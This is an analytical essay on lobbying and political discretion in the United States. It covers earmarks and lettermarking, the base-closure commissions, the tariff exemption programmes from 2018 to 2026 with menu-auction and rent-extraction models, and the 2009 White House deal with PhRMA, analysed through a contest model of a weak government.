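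The earmark ban probably explains much of the $23 million fall in lobbying by public bodies, though the stimulus money that Congress voted in 2009 was also running out and may have contributed. Total federal lobbying had already slipped from $3.6 billion to $3.5 billion in 2010, before the ban, as Lee Drutman (2011) noted in *Are Lobbying Expenditures Really Leveling Off?* The fall among public bodies was less than 1% of that total, so the ban could not have made much difference to lobbying as a whole.

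After the earmark ban, some of the effort to fund local projects shifted to lettermarking, in which legislators write to federal agencies asking them to fund particular projects. A paper for the think tank R Street (2018) concluded that the ban had given agencies and the president wide discretion over which projects to fund. It cited John Hudak's finding that President Obama had used this discretion to move money to swing states before the 2012 election and to states with vulnerable Democratic senators in 2014. Agencies did not always favour one party, however. Mills, a political scientist who had worked at the Federal Aviation Administration, found that in one case the agency granted exemptions to Republicans and Democrats at the same rate.

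The 1995 disclosure law covers lobbying of both Congress and agencies, so a client who switched from lobbying Congress to lobbying agencies would have reported the same spending. The drop in reported spending after 2010 suggests that lobbying of agencies replaced only part of the lost business. Letters from legislators do not appear in these reports, because the law does not treat members of Congress as lobbyists.

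Large sums also escaped the ban. The *2026 Congressional Pig Book*, an annual count by Citizens Against Government Waste, a group that opposes earmarks, defines them more broadly than Congress does. It includes, for example, money for disease research that legislators add to the defence budget without putting their names to it. By this count, Congress passed an average of 9,542 earmarks a year, costing $20.9 billion, in the nine years before the moratorium. During the moratorium, the average number fell by 98% to 192 a year, but the average cost fell by only 55% to $9.4 billion.

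A Democratic Congress brought earmarks back in 2021. New House rules cap the total at half of one percent of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, according to the *Community Project Funding Guidance* from Rep. Sylvia Garcia's office. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Guidance Overview* limits each member to 20 requests. Members must post their requests online and cannot request money for businesses, according to the *FY2027 Community Project Funding Resource Guide* from Rep. Evans's office. They must also certify that they and their families have no financial interest in the project. The Senate does not limit the number of requests.

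Barring businesses from receiving earmarks removes applicants that could donate to campaigns, and publishing requests makes it easier for journalists and opponents to find the bad ones. The cap limits total earmark spending but does not make any single award less valuable. Congress approved $39 billion for 20,294 projects in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, according to *Tracking the Funds*, a summary by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. Auditors found that nearly all recipients planned to use the money for its stated purpose, but that is a much weaker test than whether the projects were worth funding. Fiscal 2025 had no earmarks because Congress passed none of the regular spending bills.

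Members of the appropriations committees still obtain a disproportionate share of earmark money. In fiscal 2026 the committees' 92 members made up 17% of Congress and obtained 39% of the money, by Citizens Against Government Waste's count. The House's draft bills for fiscal 2027 contain 6,694 projects worth $8.2 billion, and House appropriations chairman Tom Cole obtained the most, $188.4 million for his district. Roll Call's *Top GOP appropriators dominate earmarks in House bills* (2026) found that the Republican majority obtained 59% of the money and that no Democrat ranked among the top 50 recipients.

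The House has also started to loosen its limits, again allowing earmarks for hospitals and other health providers after a three-year bar (Roll Call, *Labor-HHS-Education earmarks are back in House, with limits*, 2026). *Rogers earmarks money for nonprofits he helped launch* (Roll Call, June 2026) is about Harold Rogers of Kentucky, a veteran of the appropriations committee. A rule against financial interests may not cover a legislator who founded an organisation but earns nothing from it.

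### Spending and lobbying over time

Earmarks show how lobbyists respond to one small programme, and some economists have looked for the same response in national totals. John Lott argued in 2000 that American campaigns had become more expensive mainly because government had grown, which made winning office more valuable. Federal spending and campaign spending both rose from the 1970s, but any two series that rise for decades will be correlated, whether or not one drives the other. Campaign money is also an imperfect measure of what interest groups spend, since much of it comes from individuals who are not seeking a particular government decision.

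Lobbying could also drive spending, in which case limits on lobbying would do more good than limits on the budget. *Interest Group Activity and Government Growth* (Sobel and Clark, 2016) allows for causation in both directions. In its model, extra lobbying increases spending, but with diminishing returns, and higher spending attracts lobbying until more lobbying is no longer profitable. Lobbying and spending settle at levels where both relationships hold, so a change in either relationship affects both levels.

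Sobel and Clark tested the model with a method named after the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve a prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. The two economists compared federal spending with two measures of interest-group activity, reported lobbying expenditure and the payroll of political organisations in Washington, using both calendar-year and fiscal-year budget figures. In three of the four tests, spending and interest-group activity each helped to predict the other. In the fourth, spending predicted payroll, but the evidence that payroll predicted spending narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance.

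But they had only 15 annual observations. They used year-to-year changes and, in the lobbying tests, two years of past values, which left about a dozen data points to estimate five coefficients. The period also includes the financial crisis of 2008, when Congress voted for the bank bailout and the stimulus, and one such episode can dominate such a short series. Timing is also weak evidence of cause, because a bank that expects a bailout will start lobbying before Congress spends the money. Sobel and Clark hoped that researchers would repeat the test with more data.

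The results are compatible with the view that larger budgets attract lobbying, but they provide little support for it, because total spending includes programmes such as Social Security, which give officials few favours to sell. The earmark ban is more informative, because lobbying by public bodies fell after Congress changed who chose the projects but not how much the government spent.

### One list of bases

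Banning earmarks stopped legislators from adding local projects. Persuading them to end one is harder, because one district bears the loss while the whole country shares the savings. Suppose the Defense Department wants to close 30 bases in 30 of the 435 House districts. Each closure saves the nation 100 and costs its district 60 in lost jobs and trade, so the nation gains 40 per closure, or 1,200 in total. If all districts share the savings equally, each gets 100/435, or about 0.23, from one closure.

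If Congress votes on each closure separately, one member's district would lose 59.8 and the other 434 would gain 0.23 each. Legislators often support a colleague's project in return for support for their own. The threatened member needs 217 colleagues for a majority and can win each one with a favour worth slightly more than 0.23, such as a vote for a bridge. The favours are worth about 50 in all, which is less than the base is worth to the district. All 30 threatened members can do the same, so no base closes.

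Now suppose Congress votes once on the whole list. The savings come to 3,000, and each of the 405 unaffected districts gains about 6.9. A member who wants to save one base has to defeat the entire list, which means finding 217 favours worth 6.9 each, or about 1,500 in total, to avoid a loss of 53.

The package makes it hopeless for any of the 30 threatened members to fight alone, but they could combine. They would need 188 more votes for a simple majority, at a cost of about 1,300. Together they stand to lose almost 1,600, so buying those votes would still be worthwhile if they could agree on how to share the cost. Under the American procedure, however, a simple majority is not enough. The list takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and a president who has approved the list can veto the resolution. To override the veto, opponents in the House need 290 votes. The 30 members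 would have to win over 260 colleagues at a cost of about 1,800, which is more than they would lose if the list took effect.

Legislators suspected presidents of closing military bases to punish opponents, and in 1977 Congress required advance notice and environmental studies for major closures. The Defense Department closed no major bases in the following decade. Dick Armey, a Texas congressman and former economics professor, then proposed letting a commission choose which bases to close, and Congress created the first one in 1988.

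A 1990 law set out the procedure for later rounds. The Defense Department publishes its criteria and proposes a list, and an independent commission reviews it in public hearings. The commission can change an entry only if the department has deviated substantially from the criteria or from its plan for the size of the armed forces. The president can send the list back once for revision but must then approve or reject it as a whole. If the president approves it, Congress has 45 days to vote it down. Congress cannot amend the list, so members cannot trade votes to get individual bases removed.

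| Round | Major bases closed | Vote to reject the list (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 43–381 (House) |
| 1991 | 26 | 60–364 (House) |
| 1993 | 28 | 12–83 (Senate) |
| 1995 | 27 | 75–343 (House) |
| 2005 | 22 to 24, depending on the count | 85–324 (House) |

Some members voted to reject a list knowing that it would take effect anyway, so they could show their constituents that they had fought for the base. The Defense Department estimates that the five rounds save about $12 billion a year. It is hard to know how many of these bases would eventually have closed without a commission, especially after the Cold War ended, but given the contrast with the previous decade, the commissions probably had a large effect.

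### Pressure on the commission

The procedure did not end lobbying over bases, because each town still had as much to lose. States and towns hired lobbying firms and retired officers to argue for their bases and find errors in the department's figures. But unlike members of Congress, the commissioners did not need a town's votes or its representative's support, and they heard the arguments in public. For the 2005 round, Congress also required seven of the nine commissioners to agree before they could add a base to the list, which made it harder for a town to save its base by proposing another for closure.

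The 2005 commission removed several well-known bases from the department's closure list, including the submarine base at New London in Connecticut and Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. John Thune had won a Senate seat in South Dakota the year before, partly by arguing that he was better placed to protect Ellsworth. The commission gave a reason that others could check, that moving the base's bombers to Texas would save almost nothing, but political influence may also have played a part.

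The most damaging interference came from the White House. In 1995 the commission listed two large aircraft-repair depots, at McClellan Air Force Base in California and Kelly Air Force Base in Texas. Both states mattered in the 1996 presidential election. President Clinton accepted the list but announced a plan to keep much of the work at the two sites under private contractors. Republicans accused him of breaking the bargain, and Congress refused his administration's requests for more rounds, authorising the 2005 round only after he had left office.

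Officials used the 2005 round to move units and rebuild facilities as well as to close bases, and its one-time cost rose from the department's estimate of about $21 billion to $35 billion. Congress's auditors calculated that the expected net savings over 20 years had shrunk by 72%, to about $10 billion. From 2012 the department asked for a new round in several successive budgets, estimating that it had about a fifth more capacity than it needed, and Congress refused each time. Refusing was easy because Congress had committed itself only to particular rounds. Once the 2005 round ended, it could keep bases open by doing nothing, whereas leaving an international agreement can provoke retaliation from other countries.

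The worked example helps explain the refusals. A member who cannot guess which bases a future commission would close faces a 30 in 435 chance of losing 60, an average loss of about 4.1. The expected gain is 6.9, so this member should agree to a new round. If the savings fell short by 72%, as in 2005, the gain would shrink to 1.9, less than the average loss, and the member should refuse. Many legislators can also guess which bases are at risk. If all 30 closures would come from 100 vulnerable districts, each faces an average loss of 18, and their representatives have good reason to seek seats on the armed services committees, which write the bill that would authorise a round.

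## US tariffs and their exemptions, 2018 to 2026

Congress let a commission choose which military bases to close, but required it to follow published criteria and submit a single list. Congress has also given the president much of its power over tariffs, with far looser limits. The Constitution assigns tariffs to Congress, which has long passed laws letting the president adjust them, according to *Presidential Use of Tariff Authorities Is Focus of New Report*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Since 2018 officials have used such laws to tax hundreds of billions of dollars of imports and then to decide which imports are exempt. The results show how lobbying changes when a legislature passes a decision to an executive with wide discretion.

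### How tariffs moved to the president

Until 1934 Congress set most tariffs itself, product by product. The Smoot–Hawley Act of 1930 fixed rates on thousands of goods, and members traded votes to protect their local industries. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider studied the hearings and found that many producers came to ask for protection, while the people who would pay for it mostly stayed away.

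The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president raise or lower tariffs by up to half under agreements with other countries, without a vote in Congress on each agreement. There were two reasons to expect this to weaken lobbies. The whole country elects the president, so one industry's votes matter less to him than to a member of Congress whose district depends on that industry. And an agreement that cuts an American tariff also cuts a foreign one, which gives American exporters a reason to fight the industry losing protection. American tariffs fell over the following decades, but inflation also eroded those Congress had fixed in cents per unit, and treaties later capped most rates.

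The argument about exporters holds only when the president lowers tariffs in exchange for concessions from other countries. Later laws let him raise tariffs without a trade agreement, in which case exporters gain nothing and may face retaliation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described five current statutes that authorise the president or an agency to impose tariffs, with varying discretion and, in some cases, only after an agency investigation. The two most relevant here are Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers threats to national security.

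### Asking for an exemption

In July 2018 the first Trump administration used Section 301 to put a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods. Over the next 14 months it extended the tariffs to almost all imports from China, worth $550 billion a year, at an average rate of about 20%. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how companies obtained exemptions. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade negotiating agency, imposed the tariffs and decided on exemptions.

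Importers filed a separate request for each product. USTR's stated criteria favoured products that buyers could not get outside China, that were not strategically important to China, and on which a tariff would seriously harm American interests. An approval was backdated to the start of the tariff, lasted a year and could be renewed. It also covered every company that imported the same product. By Olson's reasoning, this should have discouraged lobbying, because competitors who had spent nothing on it would share the benefit. Importers still filed 52,747 requests in four rounds.

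Congress had an older process for exempting products from tariffs. Members introduced bills to suspend the tariff on single products, and Congress combined them into packages that passed only if nobody objected. From 1999 to 2006 members introduced more than 1,400 such bills, covering tariffs worth $1.6 billion. Research cited by Fotak and colleagues found that a suspension was less likely to succeed when other firms opposed it. Any member could block a package on behalf of an opposing firm, and because packages needed both parties' support, they were hard to use to punish one party's donors. USTR, by contrast, decided each request separately and alone, with no vote afterward.

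### Favours or information

Fotak and colleagues matched the requests to publicly traded companies and had complete data for 7,015, of which USTR approved 14.6%. They compared approvals with each company's lobbying and with donations by its political action committee (PAC), a fund through which employees and shareholders give to candidates. Requests were 3.94 percentage points more likely to be approved when the company's Republican giving, relative to its size, was one standard deviation higher. The same increase in Democratic giving was associated with a 3.40-point lower chance of approval.

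Adding these effects to the average approval rate gives the 18.5% and 11.2% in press reports such as Portside's *Firms That Donated to Republican Party Avoided Tariffs in Trump First Term*. Both figures are estimates of an average request's chance of approval after larger donations. They are not the approval rates of two separate groups of donors, because three quarters of the requests from donors came from companies that gave to both parties. About $35,000 in Republican donations raised the chance of approval from one in seven to nearly one in five, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024).

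Lobbying can also influence officials honestly, by giving them facts they lack. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying was associated with a 2.15-percentage-point higher chance of approval. This could reflect favoritism or better information, since a company that spends more may argue its case better. The penalty for Democratic donations is much harder to explain by better information, because giving money to the opposition does not make a company's evidence worse. The effect of lobbying also became statistically unreliable in comparisons of companies within the same state, while the effects of donations remained.

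The Commerce Department ran a second exemption programme, for the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. It published requests for comment, and an inspector general oversaw its work. It approved 89% of 14,671 requests from listed companies, and neither donations nor lobbying made any measurable difference. Fotak and colleagues credit the stronger oversight, but that may not be the whole explanation. The two programmes differed in other ways, and an agency that approves nearly every request has little room to favour anyone. In 2021 the inspector general also concluded that the department's decisions were not transparent or based on objective evidence.

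The main threat to the study's conclusions is that companies do not choose their donations at random. The study therefore used donations from the 2016 election, before anyone had reason to prepare for the tariffs. Share prices fell when the administration announced the tariffs, which suggests that investors were surprised. The results held when the study excluded Republican-leaning states or the industries that gave most to Republicans, and when it accounted for the number of jobs at each company. Because the exemptions did not exist in 2016, companies could not have been buying them with these donations. The evidence therefore points to officials rewarding past support and punishing past opposition, without any bargain made in advance.

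One of the study's control variables looks wrong. The researchers estimate that products on China's list of strategic industries were 67 percentage points less likely to win an exemption, and say USTR virtually never exempted them. But in their summary figures, these products made up 62% of approvals and only 35% of refusals. The effects of donations also appear in a version of the analysis that leaves out all of USTR's criteria, so they do not depend on this variable.

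The researchers estimate that political spending added only 94 approvals to the 928 that USTR would have granted without it, after subtracting punishments from rewards. In the five days around an approval, the applicant's share price rose by about half a percent more than market movements would predict, or about $51 million for the median company. The researchers extrapolate this to $57 billion for all the approvals they studied. That is probably much too high, because it exceeds the $34 billion that the tariffs raised in their first year, and each approval lasted only a year unless USTR renewed it. But if the true value of an approval were a tenth as large, a 3.9-point better chance would still be worth about $200,000 per request. The average company filed 19 requests, so it stood to gain far more than influence cost.

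### What a favour costs

In Tullock's contest the price of a favour depends on how many rivals want it and how much they value it. The menu auction, another model of lobbying, adds an official who cares about the public. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set it out in 1986, and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman applied it to tariffs in 1994. Each interest group offers the government a menu, a list of what it will pay under each possible policy. The government then chooses a policy and collects only the payments promised for that one. It chooses the policy that maximises

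C + aW,

where C is the total of the payments and W is the welfare of everyone in the country, including the groups themselves. The weight *a* is the number of dollars it takes to compensate the government for one dollar of lost welfare.

Suppose a tariff would bring an industry 30 and cost everybody else 40, so that total welfare W falls by 10. The government values welfare at *a*W, so it refuses the tariff if nobody pays. An industry that lobbies alone has to pay 10*a* to make up the difference, which can be much less than its gain of 30. The tariff costs it 2 if *a* is 0.2 and 10 if *a* is 1. If *a* is above 3, the payment would exceed 30, and the industry gives up.

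Suppose that 25 of the 40 in costs falls on manufacturers who use the protected product, and that they are organised. They can offer the government up to 25 to refuse the tariff. If *a* is 0.2, the industry still wins, but it must match that offer and compensate the government for the lost welfare, so it pays 25 + 2 = 27. If *a* is 1, it would need to pay 35, which is more than the tariff is worth to it, so the manufacturers win. They must still pay at least 20, because the industry is willing to pay 30 and the government puts the harm at 10.

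| Who lobbies | *a* | Result | Payment to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The industry alone | 0.2 | Tariff | Industry pays 2 |
| The industry alone | 1 | Tariff | Industry pays 10 |
| The industry alone | 4 | No tariff | None |
| Industry and manufacturers | 0.2 | Tariff | Industry pays 27 |
| Industry and manufacturers | 1 | No tariff | Manufacturers pay 20 |
| Industry and manufacturers | 4 | No tariff | None |

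Organised opposition therefore protects the public only when officials care enough about welfare, and mainly makes officials richer when they care little. In Tullock's contest the losers have also spent their money, whereas in this model, a menu auction, a losing group pays nothing because its offer depended on getting its way. Lobbyists' fees are more like spending in a contest, since the client owes them whatever happens.

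In the menu auction model, allies can add their offers together. Boylan (1995), in *An optimal auction perspective on lobbying*, gives an example in which one group gains 3 from policy X and two others gain 2 each from policy Y. In a menu auction the government chooses Y, because the two groups together value it at 4, and they pay a total of 3. If only the highest single bid counts, neither of them can offer more than 2, and X wins. Olson's free-rider problem is a reason to doubt that allies can always pool their money.

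### Why the estimates of *a* are so high

Economists estimate *a*, the weight officials give to national welfare, by working backwards from the protection industries receive. Suppose a tariff of *t* per cent is worth $4t million to an industry and costs the country as a whole $0.1t² million, since the harm from a tariff grows roughly with the square of its rate. A lone lobby will buy the rate that maximises 4t − a · 0.1t², which is t = 20/a. The industry therefore gets a 20% tariff if *a* is 1, but only 0.4% if *a* is 50. An economist who sees low protection in an organised industry infers that officials care a great deal about welfare.

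The best-known studies inferred this. In 1999, Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi used American trade barriers from 1983 to estimate that the government put about 98% of its weight on welfare, which implies that *a* is about 50 or more. In 2000, Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay estimated that *a* was above 3,000. An official with an *a* of 3,000 would turn down $1 million for any favour that did the public more than $333 of harm, and it is hard to believe that the officials who ran American trade policy behaved this way.

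The amounts that lobbies pay suggest the opposite. In the model a lone lobby pays *a* times the harm, so if an industry pays $2 million for protection that costs the country $100 million, *a* is only 0.02. The two kinds of evidence could be consistent if something other than officials' concern for welfare keeps protection low. Treaties cap many tariffs, foreign governments retaliate against new ones, and rival lobbies hold each other back, so rates may stay low even when officials are cheap to influence. The estimates also depend on which industries the economist counts as organised. The model's description of how lobbies bargain is more useful than these estimates of *a*.

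The tariff exemptions don't fit the model easily, because most of them probably raised American welfare. Fotak and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2018 tariffs reduced American income by $1.4 billion a month. A government that gives any weight to welfare should grant a beneficial exemption without payment, so a lone lobby would pay nothing for it. Each exemption may have weakened the administration's position in negotiations with China, but this doesn't explain why donations mattered, because the effect would be the same whichever party the importer had supported.

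### Payment for not doing harm

Fred McChesney, an American legal scholar, argued in 1987 that economists had paid too much attention to favours. A politician can also threaten a group with a harmful law or tax and accept support for dropping it. He called this rent extraction. It works best on companies that have invested in something they cannot move, such as a factory or a long relationship with one supplier. In the example with two organised groups, the government collects 20 from the manufacturers even though the tariff never takes effect. An official who understands this has a reason to propose such laws and taxes.

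Boylan adds a third policy, Z, which nobody wants and which costs each of the three groups 1. The ordinary menu auction still leads to policy Y and payments of 3. But an official who could threaten to choose Z if a group refused to pay could charge each group the difference between what the chosen policy and Z are worth to it. The two winners would pay 3 each and the loser 1, for a total of 7, and the policy would still be Y. The official needs to know what each group would pay, which Boylan solves by having the groups report on one another. The groups must also believe the threat, which is harder to achieve in practice because they will soon stop paying an official who always relents.

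The China tariffs had the structure McChesney described. The administration imposed a cost on nearly every importer, kept the power to lift it for one product at a time, and refused 85% of the requests in the sample, which made the threat of refusal credible. Fotak and colleagues conclude that a government can create obstacles and then remove them for its donors. They do not show that the administration imposed the tariffs for this purpose, and its stated aims included changing China's treatment of foreign technology. Their data cover only one administration, so they leave open whether others would act the same way.

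Successful threats are hard to study because they leave the law unchanged. A researcher comparing payments with policy changes will find groups that paid and apparently received nothing, and may conclude that lobbying does not work.

### How much freedom to grant an agency

In both of these models the official's power is fixed in advance. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) makes it part of what interest groups lobby over. The model has a legislature, an agency and one regulated industry, which would like the strength of the policy, *x*, to be zero. Before it knows what conditions will be like, the legislature sets a default policy and a limit *d* on how far the agency may depart from it. The agency acts once it can see the conditions. Legislatures delegate because an agency with some freedom can adapt to events.

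The industry lobbies twice. It first offers the legislature contributions that depend on the default and the limit, as in a menu auction. Once the agency has proposed a rule, the industry spends effort on weakening it, through testimony, pressure on politicians or lawsuits. An effort of *e* weakens the rule by *e*, and costs the industry αe² and the agency βe. If the agency has enough freedom to act as it likes and wants a strength of x_A, the outcome is

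x = x_A − β/(2α).

Suppose the agency wants 10, α is 2 and β is 8. Because the agency foresees the pressure, it proposes a rule that would produce 12, which the industry's effort weakens by 4, to 8. A legislature that wants 8 should therefore prefer this agency to one that shares its own view, which would end up at 6. The legislature will also give the like-minded agency less freedom. If conditions can shift the outcome by up to 5 in either direction, a legislature that ignores contributions lets the tougher agency depart from the default by up to 5 and the like-minded one by only 3. If resisting the industry is burdensome enough for the agency, here when β reaches 40, the agency proposes no regulation and the industry spends nothing. Groll and O'Halloran suggest this outcome as a definition of capture, and it is another reason not to read low lobbying as a sign of little influence.

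Contributions lead the legislature to set a weaker default. If it gives policy a weight of λ and contributions a weight of 1 − λ, it sets the default at λ times the strength it would otherwise want. With equal weights, a legislature that would otherwise want a strength of 8 sets the default at 4. A legislature that cares only about contributions sets the default at zero and gives the agency freedom only if the agency is likely to stay close to what the industry wants once lobbied.

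The model is purely theoretical, and tariffs don't fit two of its assumptions. It includes only one industry, whereas a tariff sets producers against importers. It also assumes that the legislature can choose the limit afresh, but Groll and O'Halloran note that legislatures rarely take back powers they have delegated. The presidential veto, which protected the lists of base closures, also protects the president's tariff powers, so Congress normally needs two-thirds of both chambers to take back powers it delegated by simple majority.

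### Tariff powers in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that does not mention tariffs. The White House exempted more than a thousand products by publishing a list of them. ProPublica's *Politically connected firms benefit from Trump tariff exemptions* reported that the list included PET resin, a plastic.

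On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Within hours, Lawfare reported, the president had signed a 10% tariff on many goods under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows temporary surcharges of up to 15% for 150 days. USTR also opened new investigations under Section 301. According to Legis1, by June it had proposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners, which supply over 99% of American imports, because they had not banned goods made with forced labour. As the surcharge expired in July, the administration went ahead with double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries, according to WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). In November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that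 also justified action under Section 301.

The ruling took one statute away from the president and set him back about five months. Section 301 requires an investigation, but the investigations have covered almost all imports, so the requirement has restricted the timing of the tariffs far more than their scope. Section 232 has been no more restrictive. It does not define national security, and according to Legis1's account of a Congressional Research Service report, the administration had opened 12 investigations and completed six, and all six of those found a threat.

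The government now grants exemptions for short periods. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026), USTR extended the remaining exclusions from the 2018 China tariffs by 60 days, from 9 November 2026 to 9 January 2027, one day before the trade truce with China is due to end. A company that depends on an exclusion has to worry about its standing with the administration every few weeks. Short terms may help the government bargain with China, but they also renew the threat that McChesney described.

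### The lobbying boom

Spending on federal lobbying rose 15.9%, from $4.60 billion in 2024 to $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a count from the official filings. The 2026 total had reached $4.33 billion by the latest reported quarter. If that covers three quarters, spending at the same rate would total nearly $5.8 billion for the year.

Lobbying filings on trade rose by 42%, the largest increase among the issues that Bloomberg Government highlighted, compared with 20% for tax, 18% for manufacturing and 14% for defence. Among the agencies that lobbyists contacted, the largest increases were at USTR, the vice president's office and the National Economic Council, which advises the president. Bloomberg Tax's *K Street Windfall Mounts as Firms Navigate Tariffs* (2025) reported record spending of $908 million on tariffs and trade in the first half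 of 2025. Lobbyists do not have to divide their spending by issue, so this figure probably includes money that the same clients spent on other issues.

Part of the rise would have happened anyway. Lobbying spending grew by 5.9% in 2009 and by 6.7% in both 2017 and 2021, each the first year of a new administration. Similar growth would account for about $300 million of the $733 million increase in 2025. The remaining $430 million or so also includes lobbying on the large tax and spending bill that Congress passed that year and spending prompted by companies' new interest in artificial intelligence, so tariffs must account for less than that.

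Companies lobby more when officials have discretion, when the stakes are higher and when policy is uncertain. Uncertainty leads them to pay for forecasts and advice that they would want even if nobody could do them a favour.

Where the extra lobbying went suggests that officials' discretion mattered. USTR decides on exclusions under Section 301, so companies had an obvious reason to lobby it. The vice president and the National Economic Council cannot grant exclusions themselves, so companies that approached them were probably seeking a route to the president. Lobbying firms' revenues also suggest that discretion mattered. Ballard Partners, which has close ties to the administration, took in more than $88 million in 2025, up more than 350%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). Akin, whose practice has long focused on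 trade, grew by 15%, about as fast as lobbying in general. If clients had mainly wanted help understanding the tariffs, the trade specialists should have done better. But Ballard's growth of roughly $70 million is less than a tenth of the total increase in lobbying, and some of it was business taken from competitors.

The first round of tariffs is evidence that stakes and uncertainty affect lobbying. In 2018 and 2019 USTR already had almost complete discretion over exemptions, and importers sent it tens of thousands of requests, yet total lobbying grew by only 2.3% and 1.3%. The tariffs of 2025 applied to most of the world instead of mainly to China, and the president changed them repeatedly, sometimes within days. A lobbying boom probably required wide discretion combined with much larger sums and unpredictable rates.

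No one can fully separate these causes, because the president's discretion also produced much of the uncertainty. A rate that only Congress can change is easy to forecast, even when it is high. The months after the Supreme Court's ruling offer a partial test, because the temporary single-rate surcharge left the president less to decide than the emergency tariffs had. If discretion was the main cause, trade lobbying should have dipped in spring 2026 and recovered as the new Section 301 tariffs approached, but the yearly totals are too coarse to show whether it did. In the third quarter some firms reported record revenue and others a decline, according to Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms*, so the boom may be levelling off even though the tariffs remain.

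## The 2009 deal between the White House and the drug industry

In 2009 the Obama administration made an explicit bargain with the drug industry, which it had campaigned against, because it doubted that it could pass its health reform otherwise. The officials who granted tariff exemptions, by contrast, seem to have rewarded past supporters without agreeing anything in advance. Langtry's *Inside the West Wing* (2022) uses the drug industry bargain to motivate a model in which a government sells favours because it is weak. If the model is right, more political capital can reduce lobbying, even though a larger prize attracts it.

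### What each side gave

The reform, now known as Obamacare, extended health insurance to millions of people. With no Republican support in the Senate, it needed the votes of all 60 members of the Democratic caucus (Los Angeles Times, *Senate healthcare bill advances with rejection of imported drugs*). Industry opposition had helped defeat President Clinton's reform in 1994. *Lobby E-Mails Show Depth of Obama Ties to Drug Industry* (Baker, New York Times, 2012) quotes a Democratic official who said there was "no way we had the votes" if PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, was opposed.

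The White House first asked the industry for $100 billion over ten years and settled for $80 billion. Part of this was a 50% discount on brand-name drugs for patients in the "doughnut hole", a gap in the drug coverage of Medicare, the public insurance for older people. The rest was a new fee and larger rebates to Medicaid, the public insurance for poorer people. PhRMA also spent nearly $70 million on advertisements supporting the reform, through two advocacy groups that the White House helped to organise, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Emails Show White House Helped Create Third-Party Advertising Initiative*.

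President Obama announced the agreement in the White House's *Statement from the President Obama on Agreement to Bring Down Drug Prices* (2009), which mentioned the discounts but not what the industry got in return. Those terms became public mainly through emails that the Republican-led House committee obtained from the industry. *The 80 Billion Dollar Sellout* (Mayer, 2012) reproduced the committee staff's memo on the emails. Obama had supported letting Americans import cheaper drugs, but on 3 June 2009 his health adviser Nancy-Ann DeParle told PhRMA's lobbyist that the White House would oppose this, "based on how constructive you guys have been". PhRMA's summary of the deal also listed promises that the law would not impose price controls in Medicare's drug programme or let Medicare negotiate prices.

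The promise about negotiation is the least certain part of the deal. In August 2009 the White House said the subject had not explicitly come up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House deal with drug firms draws flak*, while PhRMA's president believed he had an understanding. The final law matched the industry's version. White House lawyers later compared the deal with the law. Their comparison, in the Obama Presidential Library's *HECC Health Reform* (2026), records that Congress dropped a House provision on negotiation, that importation failed in the Senate, and that the companies contributed $84.8 billion. Baker cites an estimate that the contribution exceeded $100 billion because House Democrats added costs.

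### One government against many lobbies

Langtry's model has one government and many interest groups, each of which wants one law. Law *i* is worth πᵢ to its group, and the government loses απᵢ if the group gets its way. α measures how harmful the law is and is above 1, so the harm exceeds the group's gain. The government wins legislators' votes with political capital, such as ministerial posts, committee seats or visits to their districts. Interest groups lobby by, for example, offering legislators well-paid second jobs or campaigning among their voters.

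The game has two stages. In the first, the government bargains with every group, and a group can make a contribution in return for its law. The government concedes that law and adds the contribution to its political capital. In the second stage it divides its capital among the remaining laws, and each group sees the amount *K* set against it before choosing how much to lobby, *L*. The government wins with probability

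p = K/(K + L),

as in Tullock's contest, except that the government is now one of the rivals.

A group gains π · L/(K + L) − L on average, so it keeps spending until πK/(K + L)² = 1, which gives

L = √(πK) − K.

If the law is worth 100 and the government commits 25, the group spends 25 and wins half the time. If the government commits 64, the group spends only 16. If it commits 100, the group spends nothing, because even the first dollar of lobbying would buy a chance worth no more than a dollar.

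Now suppose deals are impossible. Each extra unit of capital helps less in a contest than the one before, so the government spreads its capital over all the laws in proportion to their stakes. Let Z be its capital divided by the total stakes. Then K = πZ, the government wins each contest with probability √Z, and each group's lobbying is π(√Z − Z).

| Z | Government's chance of winning each contest | Lobbying as a share of the stakes | Lobbying plus political capital spent, as a share of the stakes |
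|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 80% | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A very weak government faces little lobbying because groups can beat it cheaply. Strengthening it initially increases lobbying, which peaks when Z is 0.25. Beyond that point, extra capital discourages groups, and at Z = 1 they give up. A reformer who slightly strengthens a weak government may see more lobbying and wrongly conclude that the reform has failed.

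The same formula separates political capital from hand-outs. If Z is 0.64 and the government takes on twice as many decisions with the same capital, Z falls to 0.32 and lobbying roughly triples, from 16% of the original stakes to 49%. This supports Somin's warning about governments that do more than they can manage, though the remedy could be fewer functions or more capital.

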